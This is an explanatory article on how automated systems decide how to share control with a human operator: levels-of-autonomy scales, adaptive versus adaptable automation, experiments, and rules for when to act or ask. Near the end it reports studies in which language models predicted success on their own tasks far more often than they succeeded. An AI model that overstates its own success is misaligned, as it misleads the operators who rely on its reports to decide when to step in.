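# Automated systems that decide how to share control with a human operator

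## What it means for a system to decide how control is shared

Many automated systems work alongside a human operator, a person who can approve, supervise, correct or replace the system. An autopilot has a pilot, for example, and a delivery robot often has a remote operator. Designers usually decide in advance what the system and the operator each do, but some systems decide this while they run. These systems have two levels of reasoning. The object level does the task, such as planning a route or writing code, and the meta level monitors the object level and decides how the system and operator divide control.

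A cooperation level is a division of control that the meta level can choose. Many papers call this a "level of autonomy", and several published scales rank these levels from fully manual to fully automatic.

### A delivery robot at a crosswalk

Suppose that a small robot carries parcels between the buildings of a university campus, and that its route takes it over a busy crosswalk. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, simulated a robot of this kind. The object level plans the crossing: when to leave the kerb and what path to take. The meta level has a different question to answer, which is how far the robot should carry out that plan by itself. It has four cooperation levels to choose from:

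- The robot crosses alone, and no human takes part. Basich and colleagues call this unsupervised autonomy.
- The robot crosses while the operator watches, ready to stop it or take the controls (supervised autonomy). An intervention of this sort, which the robot has not requested, is an override.
- The robot asks first and waits at the kerb until the operator approves (verified autonomy). If the operator refuses, the robot stays where it is and has to try something else.
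- The operator moves the robot across, by remote control or by hand (no autonomy).

Approval and supervision need a person at different moments, and sometimes only one of them makes sense. Basich and colleagues also simulated a car that must pull into the oncoming lane to get around an obstacle. The car may ask for approval before it pulls out. Once it is in the oncoming lane, the designers allow only supervision or control by the operator, because stopping there to wait for an answer would be dangerous. A delivery robot halfway across a road faces much the same danger.

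More autonomy does not always lower the cost of a task. The highest level of autonomy that the operator will tolerate usually has the lowest cost, but an operator who keeps overriding a robot while it crosses a street may spend more effort than one who answers a single question before it starts. Basich and colleagues therefore define a system's competence as the cooperation level with the least expected cost, given how the operator actually responds. By this definition, an operator who underrates the robot makes it less competent, even if its planning and sensors stay the same.

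### Sharing control and trading control

Human factors researchers use "shared control" more narrowly than people do in ordinary speech, where it means any arrangement in which a person and a machine both have a part. Sheridan and Verplank wrote in 1978 that a human and a computer share control when they work on the same task at the same time, and trade control when they work on it at different times. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) takes its definitions from them.

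Some cars share control of the steering with the driver by applying a gentle torque to the wheel to guide the driver towards the centre of the lane. The driver feels the torque and can push against it, and the wheel's angle still sets the angle of the tyres, so both steer at the same time. A car trades control instead if it steers by itself until the driver takes over, and then leaves the steering to the driver.

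The definitions do not always separate sharing control from trading it. A car in which the driver steers and the computer controls the speed can fit either description, depending on whether one treats driving as one task or two. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, counts this as sharing because the driver and the computer handle complementary parts of one function. De Winter and colleagues look at steering and speed separately, and describe a driver with adaptive cruise control as having traded away control of the speed.

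By the stricter definition, all four cooperation levels at the crosswalk are forms of trading, even the supervised crossing, which looks most like sharing, because at any moment either the robot or the operator is moving the robot. De Winter and colleagues complain that researchers often use "shared control" for this arrangement, in which the automation executes the task and the human monitors it.

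Trading control raises problems that sharing it mostly avoids. Somebody has to decide when control should pass and to whom, and Inagaki adds that it matters who makes that decision. In his example, pilots usually handle both the lateral and the vertical navigation of an aircraft during takeoff, may leave the vertical part to the automation in the climb, often hand over both in cruise, and may take one of them back for the descent. Assigning each function permanently to one party would be impractical, so a designer has to decide who does what and when.

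Not every change of control comes from a meta level. Inagaki imagines pilots who have set up an automatic landing, but strong winds force them to use another runway. That runway lacks the equipment for automatic landing, so they switch off the autopilot and fly by hand. Control passes from machine to human, but no part of the system compares the alternatives. A meta level needs criteria for judging whether a change is worth making, such as the operator's workload or the expected safety of each arrangement.

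### The meta level's cycle

*Metareasoning*, Cox and Raja's introduction to a collection of research on reasoning about reasoning, divides the work of a meta level into monitoring and control. Monitoring gathers information about how the object level is doing, and control uses that information to direct the object level. When an operator is involved, monitoring and control form a cycle of five steps.

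The meta level first observes the task, the system and the operator. At the crosswalk, it would need data on how many vehicles are near, how well the robot has managed similar crossings, and whether the operator is connected and free to respond. *Adaptive Autonomy for a Human-Robot Architecture* (Mercier, Tessier and Dehais, 2008) presents a design for a component that does this in a ground robot that searches for fires. The component compares each task's expected result with its actual result. It also tries to infer the operator's goals from their commands, so that it can detect conflicts between the operator's plans and the robot's early. The team had not yet tried the design with human operators.

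The meta level then estimates, for each cooperation level the system may use in that situation, how likely the operator is to approve, refuse or override, where the robot would then end up, and how much effort the operator would spend. Designers can rule out some levels, and the autonomy profile lists those that remain. In the campus simulation, the profile at first allowed the robot only to ask for approval at a crosswalk or to leave the crossing to the operator.

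The meta level then chooses the cooperation level with the lowest expected cost, including the operator's effort. Basich and colleagues use a formal planning model to compare these costs over the whole delivery instead of one crossing at a time, so the choice of cooperation level can change the route. Where visibility at the crosswalks is poor, the simulated robot may learn to detour by way of a parking lot, because the longer route has a lower expected cost than the help it would need on the shorter one.

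If the chosen level moves control from one party to the other, a handover follows. Basich and colleagues deliberately leave the handover out of their model, though they acknowledge that a real one can be complex and take an indefinite amount of time. Their simulation therefore cannot show whether an operator who was looking elsewhere would be ready in time.

Finally, the meta level learns from the operator's response. Approvals, refusals, overrides and uneventful crossings under supervision are all evidence of what the operator will accept next time. When the simulated robot repeated one delivery many times, it asked for approval for 45.8 per cent of its actions on the first run. By the 150th run, it no longer asked for approval, carried out 87.5 per cent of its actions alone and left the rest to the operator. This took about 275 responses, all from help that the operator was giving anyway.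 The result assumes that the operator gives nearly the same answer whenever the same situation comes up, which may not be true of real people.

Even a consistent operator can look erratic to the robot. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that judges a crosswalk only by the number of vehicles close to it, while the operator also considers the visibility, the time of day or the weather. The operator might approve a crossing on a clear morning and refuse it in fog. If the number of cars were the same, the robot would record contradictory answers to what it treats as the same situation. The paper proposes treating apparent randomness as a sign that the robot's model lacks something. In its example, the operator lets the robot open a closed door half the time. Once the robot takes the size of the door into account, it can see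 that the operator approves every light door and refuses every heavy one.

### From "how long should I think?" to "who should decide?"

The theory behind such a layer is metareasoning, or reasoning about reasoning. It began in artificial intelligence largely as a way for a program to decide when to stop computing, with no human operator involved. A program that plays a board game, for example, can always examine more positions before it moves, but doing so takes time. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces the idea to 1968, when Matheson and, independently, I. J. Good proposed choosing computations by how much each is expected to improve the final decision. In the late 1980s, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the idea into a theory that treats a computation as an action like any other. A computation uses resources, mainly time, and its benefit is a better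 choice of what to do in the world.

Russell (2013), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, a conference paper of 1990 that went online in 2013, gives the benefit an exact form. Let $\alpha$ be the estimated value of the move that currently looks best. The program considers examining some other move more closely, after which its estimate for that move will be $x$, with probability density $p(x)$. The expected benefit of looking is

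$$\int_{\alpha}^{\infty} (x-\alpha)\,p(x)\,dx .$$

The integral starts at $\alpha$ because the program would still play its current best move if the revised estimate fell below $\alpha$. A computation has value only if it might change the decision. The program repeatedly carries out the computation with the highest benefit minus cost, and makes its move once no computation's benefit exceeds its cost.

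The method worked well in the board game Othello. *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1989) reported a program that soundly beat a standard search method while examining significantly fewer positions. Russell's refined version won six of eight games against a standard search six moves deep. Eight games are too few to measure playing strength precisely, but the program examined about 76,000 positions to its opponent's 4.6 million, roughly a sixtyfold reduction.

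Researchers still work on this form of the problem. Budd, Lacerda and Hawes (2026), in *Think Fast! Learning to Control Online Reasoning in Stochastic Environments*, consider a robot in a radioactive area, where every second of planning adds to its exposure. Their meta level learns when, where and for how long to plan, so that the robot can pause to plan in safer spots and then cross the dangerous ones without stopping. They also point out that metareasoning itself takes effort and has to save more than it uses.

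A meta level of this classical kind would let the delivery robot work out whether another second of planning is worth the delay at the kerb. But if the robot's model contains no information about visibility, more planning with the same model will not supply it. The operator may be able to see that a parked van hides the oncoming traffic. When the operator is available, the meta level can give them the decision as well as choose between acting and planning for longer, so how long to plan becomes one part of the question of who should decide.

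Much of the older logic still applies. Like a computation, a question to the operator improves the decision only if the answer could change what the robot does. If the operator would approve every crossing, asking only delays the robot, though a law or a cautious designer may still require it. *Competence and Trust for Human-Autonomy Teams* (2023), a blog post about a talk by Connor Basich, classes the choice of a cooperation level as a new type of metareasoning because the level governs the system's entire reasoning process.

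The extended problem is harder because a robot that asks for help uses the operator's time, whereas the game-playing program uses only its own. The operator may also be slow to answer, or wrong. Mercier and colleagues observe that in most of the studies they reviewed, the machine accepts the operator's commands without evaluating them. A meta level that treats the operator as infallible in this way will ask too often and trust the answers too much.

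The word "metareasoning" does not reliably identify systems with a layer of this kind, because researchers do not agree on a definition, as Cox and Raja acknowledge, and much of the relevant work uses other terms. Basich and colleagues place their work in the tradition of "adjustable autonomy". Mercier and colleagues give their robot an "authority sharing function", separate from the functions that plan and assess the situation, and Inagaki writes of "adaptive function allocation". In computer security, *Agentic AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) proposes a layer of "meta-cognitive judgement" that governs when and how a system may take decisions autonomously. *Don't Start What You Can't Finish* (2026) uses the older term. It studies software agents built on large language models when they receive a request, and treats their choice between answering, asking for clarification, requesting support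 and abstaining as a minimal case of metareasoning.

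## Levels fixed in advance, chosen by the operator, or chosen by the system

The delivery robot chooses a cooperation level whenever it reaches a crosswalk. A fixed autonomy level is one that the designer sets and the system cannot change in operation. Designers often pick it from a published scale. The three scales that come up repeatedly in the literature were designed for quite different uses, although they look like versions of one idea.

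### Three scales and their purposes

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles, whose operators work through sensors and mechanical arms. A ten-level scale of who makes a decision goes back to their report. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, gives the scale in its later, widely used form, which amounts to this:

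| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the human decides and acts unaided |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation once the human agrees |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the human objects within a set time |
| 7 | Acts, and always tells the human afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the human on request |
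| 9 | Acts, and decides for itself whether to tell the human |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the human |

The numbered levels vary along more than one dimension. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how many options the computer offers. At level 5 the computer acts only if the human agrees, while at level 6 it goes ahead if the human doesn't respond. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the computer reports to the human afterwards.

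A robot that waits at the kerb for approval is at level 5. The supervised crossing does not fit any level exactly, because its operator can step in while the robot is moving. The scale covers only operators who have a say before the robot acts or receive a report afterwards.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers designers a way to decide which functions to automate and how far. It divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. A hospital system might flag abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment and deliver the drug through an infusion pump. Each stage has its own level of automation, so a system has a profile of four levels instead of a single number. To compare profiles, a designer first looks at the likely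 effects on people, including workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill, and then at the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong action.

The best-known levels apply to cars. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016, defines six. At Level 0 the driver does everything. A Level 1 system controls either the steering or the speed, and a Level 2 system controls both, but the driver must keep supervising. From Level 3 upwards the system performs the whole driving task while it is switched on. A Level 3 system may still prompt the driver to take over. A Level 4 system does not depend on a driver but works only in certain places or conditions, and a Level 5 system would have no such limits.

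J3016 is mainly a vocabulary. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), a report for the standard's tenth anniversary, describes how the standard began as common terminology for engineers and later expanded to recognise the human's roles. Its definitions focus on how driving is divided between the human and the system. SAE International leaves hazard warnings out of the levels, for instance, because a warning neither does any of the driving nor changes the driver's part in it. The vocabulary has spread well beyond engineering, and Božović (2026) explained it to Engadget's readers in August 2026 in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation ...*.

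### What a single number hides

Suppose one hospital system makes the diagnosis automatically and leaves the treatment to the physician, while another leaves the diagnosis to the physician and selects the treatment automatically. Neither is clearly more automated, because nobody has a scale for comparing automation at one stage with automation at another. Yet the difference matters a great deal to the physician, who has to catch a wrong diagnosis from the first system and a wrong treatment from the second.

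Shneiderman's more basic objection, in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), is that both the ten levels and the SAE levels put human control and automation at opposite ends of a line, which suggests that designers must give up some of one to get more of the other. He treats control and automation as separate dimensions. An airbag is high in automation and low in human control, because nobody has time to approve its release. Playing the piano is the reverse, and a mousetrap is low in both. For complex and poorly understood tasks, he wants designs that are high in both, such as surgical robots that let surgeons make more precise incisions in organs that are hard to reach. He also thinks a design can give people too much control, which is why a self-cleaning oven keeps its door locked while it is dangerously hot.

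Cummings describes the surgical robot differently. In 2014 she called even the most advanced robotic surgery teleoperation, with the doctor guiding the instruments from a distance and in direct control. Both descriptions can be right because the surgeon chooses the movement and the machine refines it, so automation is low at the stage of choosing an action and high at the stage of carrying it out. A four-stage model can represent both levels, unlike a single number. Shneiderman accepts that the stages refine the older scale, but he thinks they still imply that full automation is the goal.

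His argument works better for whole designs than for single decisions. If the operator tells the robot to stay at the kerb and the robot classifies the road as clear, one of them has to prevail. Better displays and finer controls may make such conflicts rarer, but they will not eliminate them.

Other critics doubt that levels are much use as a guide to development. Shneiderman quotes the US Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, which found in a 2012 report that levels of autonomy were attractive but unproductive as the scientific basis for a roadmap. Manheim and Homewood (2025) argue in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that levels draw attention to who decides and who acts, but that many of the failures critics report start earlier, when a person or machine misunderstands the situation. By 2000, Sheridan himself was surprised at how seriously people had taken the published levels.

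### Why designers still fix the level

Cummings shares some of these doubts but defends the scales. Most engineers have little training in how people interact with complex systems, and many would prefer to leave the human out of the design. The levels gave them a way to picture the alternatives and a vocabulary for debating them. She adds that nobody meant the levels as rigid design criteria.

Fixing the level also has practical advantages, whatever scale the designer uses. Certification is simpler because a tester has only one arrangement to examine. A system that switches between four cooperation levels has twelve possible changes from one level to another, and any of them might come at a bad moment. Training is simpler too, since the operator learns one job. Responsibility is easier to assign when everyone knows beforehand who is supposed to be watching. If a system changes level by itself,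 an investigator has to find out which level it was using at the time and whether the operator knew. The SAE levels already help to show who should be watching. Heavy Duty Trucking, a trade magazine, describes a chart that divides them into those that need human supervision and those that do not, and reports that the US Department of Transportation used the levels in its policy on automated vehicles.

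This case rests more on reasoning than on measurement, since none of the experiments described below compared the cost of certifying fixed and changing systems. Control can also pass between the system and the operator at a fixed level. A Level 3 car, for example, remains at Level 3 when it signals the driver to take over, and the driver still has to be ready.

The main weakness of a fixed level is that the designer must choose it before knowing the conditions. Cummings argues that the right allocation depends on uncertainty as well as on the kind of task. Her example is an automated route planner, which will usually find the quickest path between two points. An accident or bad weather can make that path slow or impassable, and the planner may have no information about either. An operator, or a system with the right sensors, may be able to detect such a problem as it happens, whereas the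 designer can only estimate in advance how often it will occur.

### Who changes the level

Automation whose level can change during operation is called adaptable if the operator decides when to change it, for example by pressing a button to hand over a task. It is called adaptive if the system decides, as with the delivery robot in the first section. In a mixed-initiative arrangement, either can make the change.

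The ten-level scale also applies to the decision to change levels. A system might suggest a change and wait for the operator to agree, make the change unless the operator objects, or simply announce it. Two adaptive systems can therefore leave the operator with very different amounts of influence. Inagaki's argument that a machine should sometimes make the change without asking concerns who has final authority.

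An operator who chooses the level has to keep checking whether a change would help, and this extra task is likely to be most burdensome when the operator is already busy. Letting the system choose removes that task, but the operator may not expect or understand the changes.

Researchers use the word "adaptive" inconsistently, which affects how to read their results. In *The Effectiveness of Adaptive Automation in Human-Technology Interaction*, Saghafian, Moltubakk and colleagues (2023) reviewed 14 studies and found that some authors count both control by the human and control by the machine as adaptive automation, while others reserve the term for control by the machine. In the NASA-funded study *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues call a system truly adaptive if both the user and the system can initiate changes, which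 is closer to mixed initiative.

An adaptive system also needs a trigger. Bailey and colleagues list several kinds:

- A critical event, such as a fault or a sudden threat. Designers can plan for these, but the trigger takes no account of how well the operator is coping.
- A drop in the operator's performance. This does respond to the operator, but critics say that it needs an enormous database of how operators perform.
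- A model that predicts what the operator should be doing, given the state of the system and recent events.
- A physiological signal, such as heart rate or brain activity. The system can record it continuously, even when the operator is thinking hard and not touching any controls.

Designers can also combine these triggers, which usually change the level when a measurement passes a set threshold. This is simpler than the competence-aware robot's method of comparing the expected cost of every level it may use. Nearly all the experimental evidence concerns threshold triggers.

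### The out-of-the-loop effect

Much of the interest in changing levels comes from concern about operators who spend a long time at a high level of automation. An operator who only watches a reliable system tends to pay it less attention, gets out of practice and may not know what it is doing when it fails. Endsley and Kiris described this in 1995 as the out-of-the-loop performance problem. Saghafian and colleagues describe how it can lead to disaster when the automation fails to deal with something unexpected and operators who have lost both skill and awareness have to take over.

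*Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) takes as a starting point a 2014 meta-analysis that measured the effect across 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. The researchers counted either a higher level within a stage or automation of a later stage as more automation. They used Kendall's tau, a correlation that runs from −1 to 1, to calculate how closely the ranking by automation matched the ranking by performance.

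More automation was associated with better performance while the automation worked (tau 0.51 across 16 experiments), but with worse performance when it failed and people had to do the task by hand (tau −0.34 across nine experiments). The researchers called this the lumberjack effect, since taller trees have farther to fall. Awareness of the situation also declined overall as automation increased (tau −0.29), though it fell in five experiments, did not change in four and rose in two. The reduction in reported workload was weaker still (tau −0.24), and in two experiments people reported much more work with more automation.

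In the meta-analysis, the researchers also separately analyzed six experiments that compared automation of the analysis with automation of the choice of action. In these, the correlations were much stronger, at 0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown. The researchers concluded that people recover better if they keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions. This is plausible, since someone who has to choose has a reason to keep track of the situation. But the figures for the individual experiments suggest that only two of the six measured a return to manual control, so the −0.90 is weak evidence for a general rule.

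The researchers also rejected the popular advice that a medium level of automation is best. Each increase in automation seemed to bring some gain in routine work and some loss after a failure. An adaptive system might avoid this trade-off by using a high level most of the time and returning work to the operator often enough to keep them involved. The 18 experiments cannot show whether that works, because their purpose was to compare degrees of automation.

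### Does changing the level help?

Kaber and Endsley tested a version of this idea in 2004 with a simulated control task that included intervals of adaptive automation. According to Johnson, the level of automation mainly determined how much work got done, while the adaptive intervals significantly improved performance on a second task, monitoring for events. Johnson suggests that the intervals freed people's attention at useful moments. She gives no sample size or effect size, and she lists the paper under the title of an experiment they published in 1999, so her account is only a rough guide to what they found.

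Bailey and colleagues looked more closely at who makes the change. They ran two experiments with 40 students each and analysed data from 36 in each. The students did three tasks at once on a simulator that resembles some of a pilot's work: keeping a moving circle on a target, keeping two fuel tanks at the right level, and watching four gauges for faults the automation had missed. Only the first, the tracking task, could switch between manual and automatic.

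In the first experiment, the system controlled the switch. Every two seconds, it calculated an index of engagement from three bands of brain activity, measured by electrodes on the student's scalp. Half of the students worked with this system. Each of the others received the same sequence of switches as a student in the first group, so the switches had no connection with their own brain activity. This control separates the benefit of well-timed switches from the benefit of having switches at all.

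The two groups did not differ significantly on any of the three tasks or in reported workload. The brain signal affected only awareness of the situation, and only among students whose questionnaire answers suggested they were prone to complacency about automation.

In the second experiment, the students switched the tracking task to automatic themselves by pressing the space bar, which gave them ten seconds of help. Again, each student in a control group received another student's sequence of switches. The students who could choose did worse than the controls at managing the fuel tanks, with an average error score of 183 against 128. They also reported a heavier workload, scoring 73.5 against 60.5 on a standard questionnaire.

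Bailey and colleagues then compared the students whose brain signals triggered the switches with those who pressed the space bar. The two groups differed significantly only in workload, which was 20.3 per cent lower with the brain signals. The researchers regard this as an advantage of brain-based automation, but most of the reduction may have come from not having to decide when to switch, and little from the timing of the switches. In the second experiment, students who received somebody else's switches reported a workload of 60.5, close to the 58.6 of the students with the brain-based system.

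They also report that students who asked for automation more often tracked the target less accurately, and they infer that asking was a distraction. It is equally possible that struggling students asked for more help. Most students hardly used the option and spent about 7 per cent of the time in automatic mode, perhaps because ten seconds of help did not seem worth the trouble.

A 2012 experiment that Johnson also cites had different results. Its 36 participants trained for three hours on a simulation of a highly automated process plant and then worked for four hours, partly in noise and partly in quiet. The level of automation changed in response to events for one group and in response to the operator's performance for another, while the third group changed it themselves. No group performed clearly better than the others. The people who controlled the level themselves managed the system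 more actively and felt more confident. Those whose automation responded to their performance reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety than either of the other groups.

In this experiment, choosing the level was not the most burdensome arrangement, whereas Bailey and colleagues found that it added to the workload. Differences between the experiments could explain this. Bailey's students had 20 minutes of practice and had to ask again every ten seconds if they wanted more help. The participants in 2012 had far more training. The trigger also matters, since a system that takes over because you have made mistakes may feel like a reprimand, while one that reads your brain activity gives you less reason to worry about making them. No experiment has varied all of these factors together, so the explanation remains a guess.

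The 2012 experiment used adaptable automation as its control condition and had no group with a fixed level. It therefore provides some evidence about who should change the level, but none about whether the level should change.

Reviews do not settle whether the human or the machine should choose the level. Of the 14 studies that Saghafian and colleagues examined, six concerned cars, five concerned aerospace and one concerned ships. Performance tended to be better when the machine chose the level, at least in normal conditions, while trust and awareness tended to be higher when the human did. Results for workload depended partly on how the researchers measured it. One experiment from 2013 found that people felt less loaded when they had control, but another, from 2018, combined people's own ratings with objective measures and found lower workload when the machine had control. One of the 14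 studies found no evidence that either arrangement could maximise performance while preserving awareness. Saghafian and colleagues also found that operators tend to change the level of automation as little as possible. As a result, they may never fully understand how the system works, which lends some support to the argument about training.

Johnson's meta-analysis of 35 studies is more favourable to adaptive automation. She reports standardised effects in its favour of about 0.35 for task performance, 0.30 for safety, 0.50 for workload and 0.40 for trust. An effect of 0.5 is half a standard deviation, a moderate difference. She also found the largest gains when the operator's state triggered the change and the smallest when performance did, which agrees with the 2012 experiment.

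Johnson does not list the 35 studies, so readers cannot check her averages. The confidence intervals for performance, safety and workload all extend exactly 0.25 on either side of the estimate, which would be a strange coincidence for three different sets of measurements. Her comparison group combines fixed automation with no automation, and her adaptive group includes systems in which the user changes the level. So even if the averages are right, they cannot show that an adaptive system is better than a well-chosen fixed level or an adaptable system.

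### The robot that changed speed

*Maybe adaptive (not adaptable) automation in production* (2025) is one of the few experiments to include all three arrangements. Its title is a reply to Gloria Calhoun's 2022 argument for adaptable automation, in which she counted about ten publications on adaptive systems for every one on adaptable systems. Participants assembled a simple gearbox four times with a robot arm that held the gears, placed parts and inserted the screws. Only the arm's speed differed between the groups. In the static group it stayed at 65 per cent of its maximum. In the adaptable group people could choose 30, 65 or 100 per cent. In the adaptive group a camera tracked each person's head and hands, and the arm moved at full speed when they were more than 75 centimetres away, slowed as they came closer and stopped at 25 centimetres.

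| Group | People | Mean time per gearbox | Flow | Task demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 10 | 445.5 s | 4.68 | 1.70 |
| Adaptable | 11 | 381.3 s | 6.91 | 2.52 |
| Adaptive | 6 | 320.4 s | 8.46 | 1.83 |

Flow, meaning how absorbed people felt in the work, was significantly higher in the adaptive group than in the static group. The adaptable group reported significantly higher demands than the static group, although demands were low in all groups and the difference shrank with practice. This fits Bailey and colleagues' finding that choosing adds work. People in the adaptable group changed the speed only about once on average.

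The adaptive group finished a gearbox 28 per cent faster than the static group, but the researchers call the comparison somewhat "unfair" because the static group was limited to 65 per cent of full speed and the other two groups were not. As a rough estimate, if the whole cycle had speeded up in proportion, a static arm at full speed would have needed about 290 seconds, less than the adaptive arm took. The higher speed limit could therefore account for the entire gain. The adaptive arm may offer a way to use high speeds while slowing down near people, but the experiment had no static group at full speed to compare it with.

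The sample is also very small. The researchers recruited 31 people and dropped four after checking whether participants had noticed how the robot's speed was controlled, which left six in the adaptive group. The arm's speed is also only a small part of what a cooperation level normally covers. The robot and the person kept the same jobs throughout, and nobody had to approve an action or take one over. Later experiments with mixed-initiative robots, in which control does pass back and forth, provide evidence about handovers.

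### What the experiments leave out

Most participants in this research have been students or other novices. In the 2014 meta-analysis, only three of the 18 experiments used experts. Professional operators know what a fault looks like and may have firm views about when they want help, so they could respond differently to a system that changes level by itself.

Automation also fails much more often in the laboratory than at work. In the experiments by Bailey and colleagues, the automation missed either 10 or 35 per cent of the faults on the gauges. People who see a failure every few minutes have good reason to stay alert. The out-of-the-loop effect is most dangerous when a system has worked for months and then fails once, and a session of one hour or even four cannot reproduce that.

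Adaptive automation should help people stay in practice if it regularly gives them the work back. Johnson looked for evidence of this, but none of her studies measured whether people kept their skills over the long term. In two of them, people did the task by hand afterwards. One found no difference between adaptive and static support. The other suggested that manual performance was slightly worse after adaptive automation, because the automation had done the critical parts.

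## Deciding whether to act or ask

If a system can only act on its own decision or ask the operator, the designer of a threshold trigger can set the threshold directly by comparing the losses from each option. Researchers call asking the operator "deferral" when the system hands over a single decision.

### The rule for a single decision

Suppose that the delivery robot at the kerb has classified the road as clear. Let $p$ be the probability that it is right and $W$ the cost of a wrong decision. If the robot acts, its expected cost is $(1-p)W$. If it asks, it uses some of the operator's time and attention, at a cost of $L$. The operator may also get the answer wrong, with probability $h$, so asking costs $L + hW$ in all. The robot should act when

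$$(1-p)W < L + hW, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad p > 1 - h - \frac{L}{W}.$$

If a wrong decision carries a loss of 100 and a question a loss of 5, and the operator never errs, the robot should act only when $p$ is above 0.95. If the operator is wrong 3 per cent of the time, the threshold drops to 0.92 because the answer is less useful. Only the ratio of $L$ to $W$ matters, so a designer can judge that a bad crossing is twenty times as harmful as an interruption without putting a price on an accident.

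Now suppose the robot is overconfident and estimates $p$ at 0.96 when it is really 0.85. It calculates an expected loss of 4 from acting and 8 from asking, so it acts. The true expected loss from acting is 15, nearly twice the loss from asking. The avoidable loss of 7 is $W$ times the difference between the true probability and the threshold.

Overconfidence does harm here only if it moves the estimate across the threshold. A robot that estimates $p$ at 0.99 when it is really 0.94 will act, which is also the right choice at 0.94. Underconfidence can do harm too. If the robot estimated $p$ at 0.85 when it was really 0.96, it would ask and incur a loss of 8, when the expected loss from acting was 4.

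The rule simplifies by assuming that mistakes by the operator and the robot are equally serious, and that every question is equally burdensome. In addition, $h$ should be the operator's error rate on the cases that the robot would pass to the operator, which may be harder than average.

*Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (2026) proposes a different target for cases where people cannot agree on $W$. The designer limits how often the system fails to ask for help that would have improved the result, and the system then asks as rarely as that limit allows. This avoids having to assign a value to an error, but someone still has to decide how many missed requests are tolerable.

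### The cost of waiting

Operators rarely answer at once. If each minute of waiting at the kerb adds 1 to the penalty for asking, and the operator takes four minutes on average, the penalty rises from 8 to 12 and the threshold for acting alone falls from 0.92 to 0.88. A slow operator therefore justifies more independent action when delay matters, but not when the parcel can sit at the kerb all afternoon.

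*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) works out the effect of delay for software agents that lack a piece of information. In its running example, an agent handling a purchase doesn't know the longest delivery time its manager will accept. It can search earlier orders, which may not contain the answer, or ask the manager, who is available in any period with probability $a$. The average wait for the manager is $1/a$ periods, or two periods if the manager is available half the time. The model has separate penalties for interrupting the manager and for the time the manager spends answering.

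An agent with nothing else to do may have reason to keep searching after it has asked. If a search succeeds, the agent can withdraw the question, which saves the manager's answering time and the rest of the wait. Searching is worthwhile as long as the chance of success, multiplied by the value of the time saved, exceeds the value of the resources the search uses. In one worked case, the agent should stop searching only after five failed searches. It should ask immediately if an interruption is at most 1.5 times as bad as a period of delay, and after three failures if an interruption is eight times as bad.

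Wang and colleagues prove that having other useful work can give an agent reason to ask its question sooner. An agent that still has prices to compare can ask first and compare them while it waits, whereas searching would take time away from that work. In their example, adding one unit of other work raises the probability that the manager has to answer from 0.50 to 0.75, under the best policy in each case. Judging agents by how few questions they ask would therefore penalize some that are behaving correctly.

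The calculation changes again when several agents share one operator, because each question delays the others. Suppose task A is urgent and its answer is probably on file, while task B is less urgent and its answer probably isn't. If these are the only two tasks, the operator should answer A first. If a third task arrives that only the operator can resolve, B should go first, because A's agent will probably find the answer itself and leave the operator free. Scoring each task separately can't produce both orders.

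Wang and colleagues propose a policy that estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its average cost was within 0.07 per cent of the optimum, and 18 to 31 per cent below that of three standard rules. But they assume that every answer is correct and that the agents already know their chances of finding the information. Their theory covers when to interrupt somebody, but not how a system could detect that it is likely to be wrong.

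### Estimating the chance of being right

The simplest way to obtain $p$ from a language model is to ask for it. How useful the answer is depends on the model's calibration, which is how closely its confidence matches how often it is right. A well-calibrated model is right in about 80 per cent of the cases to which it assigns a probability of 0.8.

Language models are usually overconfident by this standard. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) gave three models 100 difficult programming tasks, then asked them whether their attempts had succeeded. GPT-5.2-Codex predicted success 73 per cent of the time and succeeded 35 per cent of the time. Gemini 3 Pro predicted 77 per cent and achieved 22 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 61 per cent and achieved 27 per cent. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chances before starting work, from the task description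 alone, and every model was still overconfident on both sets of tasks. The gap between predicted and actual success ranged from 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2 to 41 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B.

These gaps are large, but a stated confidence of 73 per cent is still below the robot's threshold of 0.92, so a system with the robot's costs would ask anyway. A model that is nearly always certain is a bigger problem. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that GPT-5.6-sol reported about 98 per cent confidence in its answers to research questions but was right about 82 per cent of the time. With the robot's costs, it would act at an expected cost of 18 when asking would cost 8. In the same audit, Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated and only mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried, so not all current models have this problem.

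A badly calibrated estimate can still be informative. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that stated confidence was useful for ranking an agent's attempts by how likely they were to succeed, but not as a probability. The designer can recalibrate the estimate by collecting past cases with known answers, finding how often the system was right at each level of stated confidence, and substituting that frequency. If the delivery robot has been right 85 per cent of the time when it reported 0.96, the meta level should use 0.85, and the robot will ask. Recalibration works only while new cases resemble the old ones.

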